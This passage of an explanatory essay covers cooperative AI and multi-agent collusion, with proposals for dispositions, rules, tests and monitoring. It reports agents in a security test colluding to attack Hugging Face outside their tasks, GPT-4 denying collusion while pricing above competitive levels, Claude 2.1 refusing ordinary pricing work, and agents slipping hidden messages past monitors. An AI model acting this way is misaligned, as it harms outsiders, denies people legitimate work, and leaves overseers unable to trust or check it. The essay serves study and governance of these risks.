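Agents can harm outsiders without competing in any market. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began working together during a security test in which the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the "collective".

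The group was highly cooperative by the measures used in the games. Of the agents that had been in contact for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their tasks. METR attributes their participation to a belief that the results would be useful to all of them and to a general inclination to help their "peers".

Some of the sacrifices were smaller than they sound, because agents looking for volunteers often approached others that had little of their budget left. They sometimes pressed hard. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Tel Aviv University sociologist Or Rubin offers three possible explanations for the behaviour. Developers train models to be agreeable, so they may give in to pressure. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of solidarity and self-sacrifice, and some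 train in groups that share a reward. The pressure fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the other two, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

Similar teamwork can be acceptable when developers arrange it. Anthropic, for example, set up a shared forum for 45 agents and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings.

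### Cooperating selectively

Cooperative AI therefore needs agents that cooperate when this serves the people affected and refuse when it does not. In the pricing game, caring about outsiders would be enough to make a shop refuse. When both shops move from $3 to $4, each gains $2 and the buyers lose $9, so a shop that gave no weight to its rival's profit would prefer that both stay at $3 if it valued a buyer's dollar at more than about 22 cents.

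To take outsiders into account, an agent first has to know they exist. The fishers in GovSim do well when they limit their catch, but the price of fish is fixed. If the price rose as the catch fell, the same agreement would also cost the people who eat the fish. Agents in Yao and colleagues' price-setting game learned to hold back equally. If the price they paid went to a supplier, their restraint cut the supplier's income from 100 to about 56, because they bought less and paid less per unit. The agents could not have learned from their own payoffs whether a supplier existed.

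Models can err by colluding or by refusing ordinary pricing work. GPT-4 denied that it would collude and then priced well above the competitive level. Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, abandoned two of three runs in a test where it was the only seller and had no rival to collude with. In one refusal, it explained that its advice could manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers. An honest shop owner has no use for an agent that refuses ordinary work and will probably switch to one that doesn't.

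### Dispositions, institutions and tests

Developers could train agents to be selective. An agent keeps its dispositions even where there are no rules or enforcer. The pricing experiments show that a sentence or two in the prompt can change how an agent behaves. Hammond and colleagues suggest changing the training data to remove tendencies such as vengefulness or a habit of seeing every gain as someone else's loss.

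A disposition that is good in one setting may do harm in another. Hammond and colleagues mention evidence that agents cooperate more in social dilemmas when they care more about future rewards. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, the same patience raised prices from the competitive level to 22% above it. Training also depends on every developer taking part. Hammond and colleagues doubt that changing agents' objectives will help much when private companies with their own interests build the agents. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained to maximise joint payoffs lost heavily to selfish ones.

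One approach is to assume that agents are selfish and design rules that make harmful cooperation unprofitable, so that it doesn't matter what an agent values or who trained it. Keppo and colleagues apply similar reasoning to competition policy. They support limits on data sharing between rivals, merger reviews that consider whether a deal would leave sellers with the same pricing goals, and a variety of algorithms in each market. Authorities can also hold an agent's owner responsible. Daniel Glad, an official in the US Justice Department, told an antitrust conference in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

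Competition law, however, developed to deal with people who make agreements. Fish and colleagues quote a 2020 warning by the economist Klein that firms may not know what strategy their pricing software has learned, which would make a case very difficult to prosecute. The contracts and mediators that helped other agents cooperate could also serve a cartel by keeping the two shops at $4, the price both prefer. Someone outside the group therefore has to decide which agreements to enforce.

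The third proposal is to test agents in groups before release. Developers mostly test each system alone, but Hammond and colleagues point out that these systems will soon interact. Each driving model followed a sensible rule, and only a test of the pair could reveal the problem. GPT-4 found the best price in all three runs of Fish and colleagues' single-seller test, but that test could not have shown how two copies would affect buyers.

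Bichler and colleagues' results are the main objection to relying on such tests. If the outcome depends on how a seller deploys the model and which other agents it meets, an audit of the model and its prompt will miss part of the risk. Even ten models, three set-ups and two prompts make 60 kinds of agent and 1,830 possible pairs, including each kind paired with itself. Testing every pair as thoroughly as Fish and colleagues tested each prompt would take about 23 million model calls for a single market with two sellers. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently after release.

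In practice these approaches can support one another, and the foundation's governance proposals combine the last two. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, an announcement from September 2026, the memo grew out of a workshop that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. It proposes action in five areas:

- Identify agents, with standard IDs and registries of models, so that people can trace an action to whoever is accountable for it.
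- Evaluate how agents behave with other systems, including tests for conflict, collusion and hostile influence.
- Monitor agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which the systems act.
- Report incidents before they spread.
- Incentivise good behaviour through liability, insurance and the standards that buyers set when they purchase AI systems.

Monitoring after release partly answers the objection to testing, because it covers the combinations that occur in practice. But *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites a study by Lee and Park in which monitors missed the agents' collusion despite reading their reasoning. Agents can also hide their messages to each other. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got secret messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, and more capable models did better than weaker ones.

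Watching prices avoids both problems, but a regulator needs to know what the competitive price would have been. Fish and colleagues knew it was 1.47 because they had chosen the formula for demand. A regulator who sees two real shops charging $4 can't tell whether they are colluding or their costs have gone up. The German petrol study got around this by comparing margins with and without pricing software. Such comparisons would be easier if regulators could look up which sellers use which agents.
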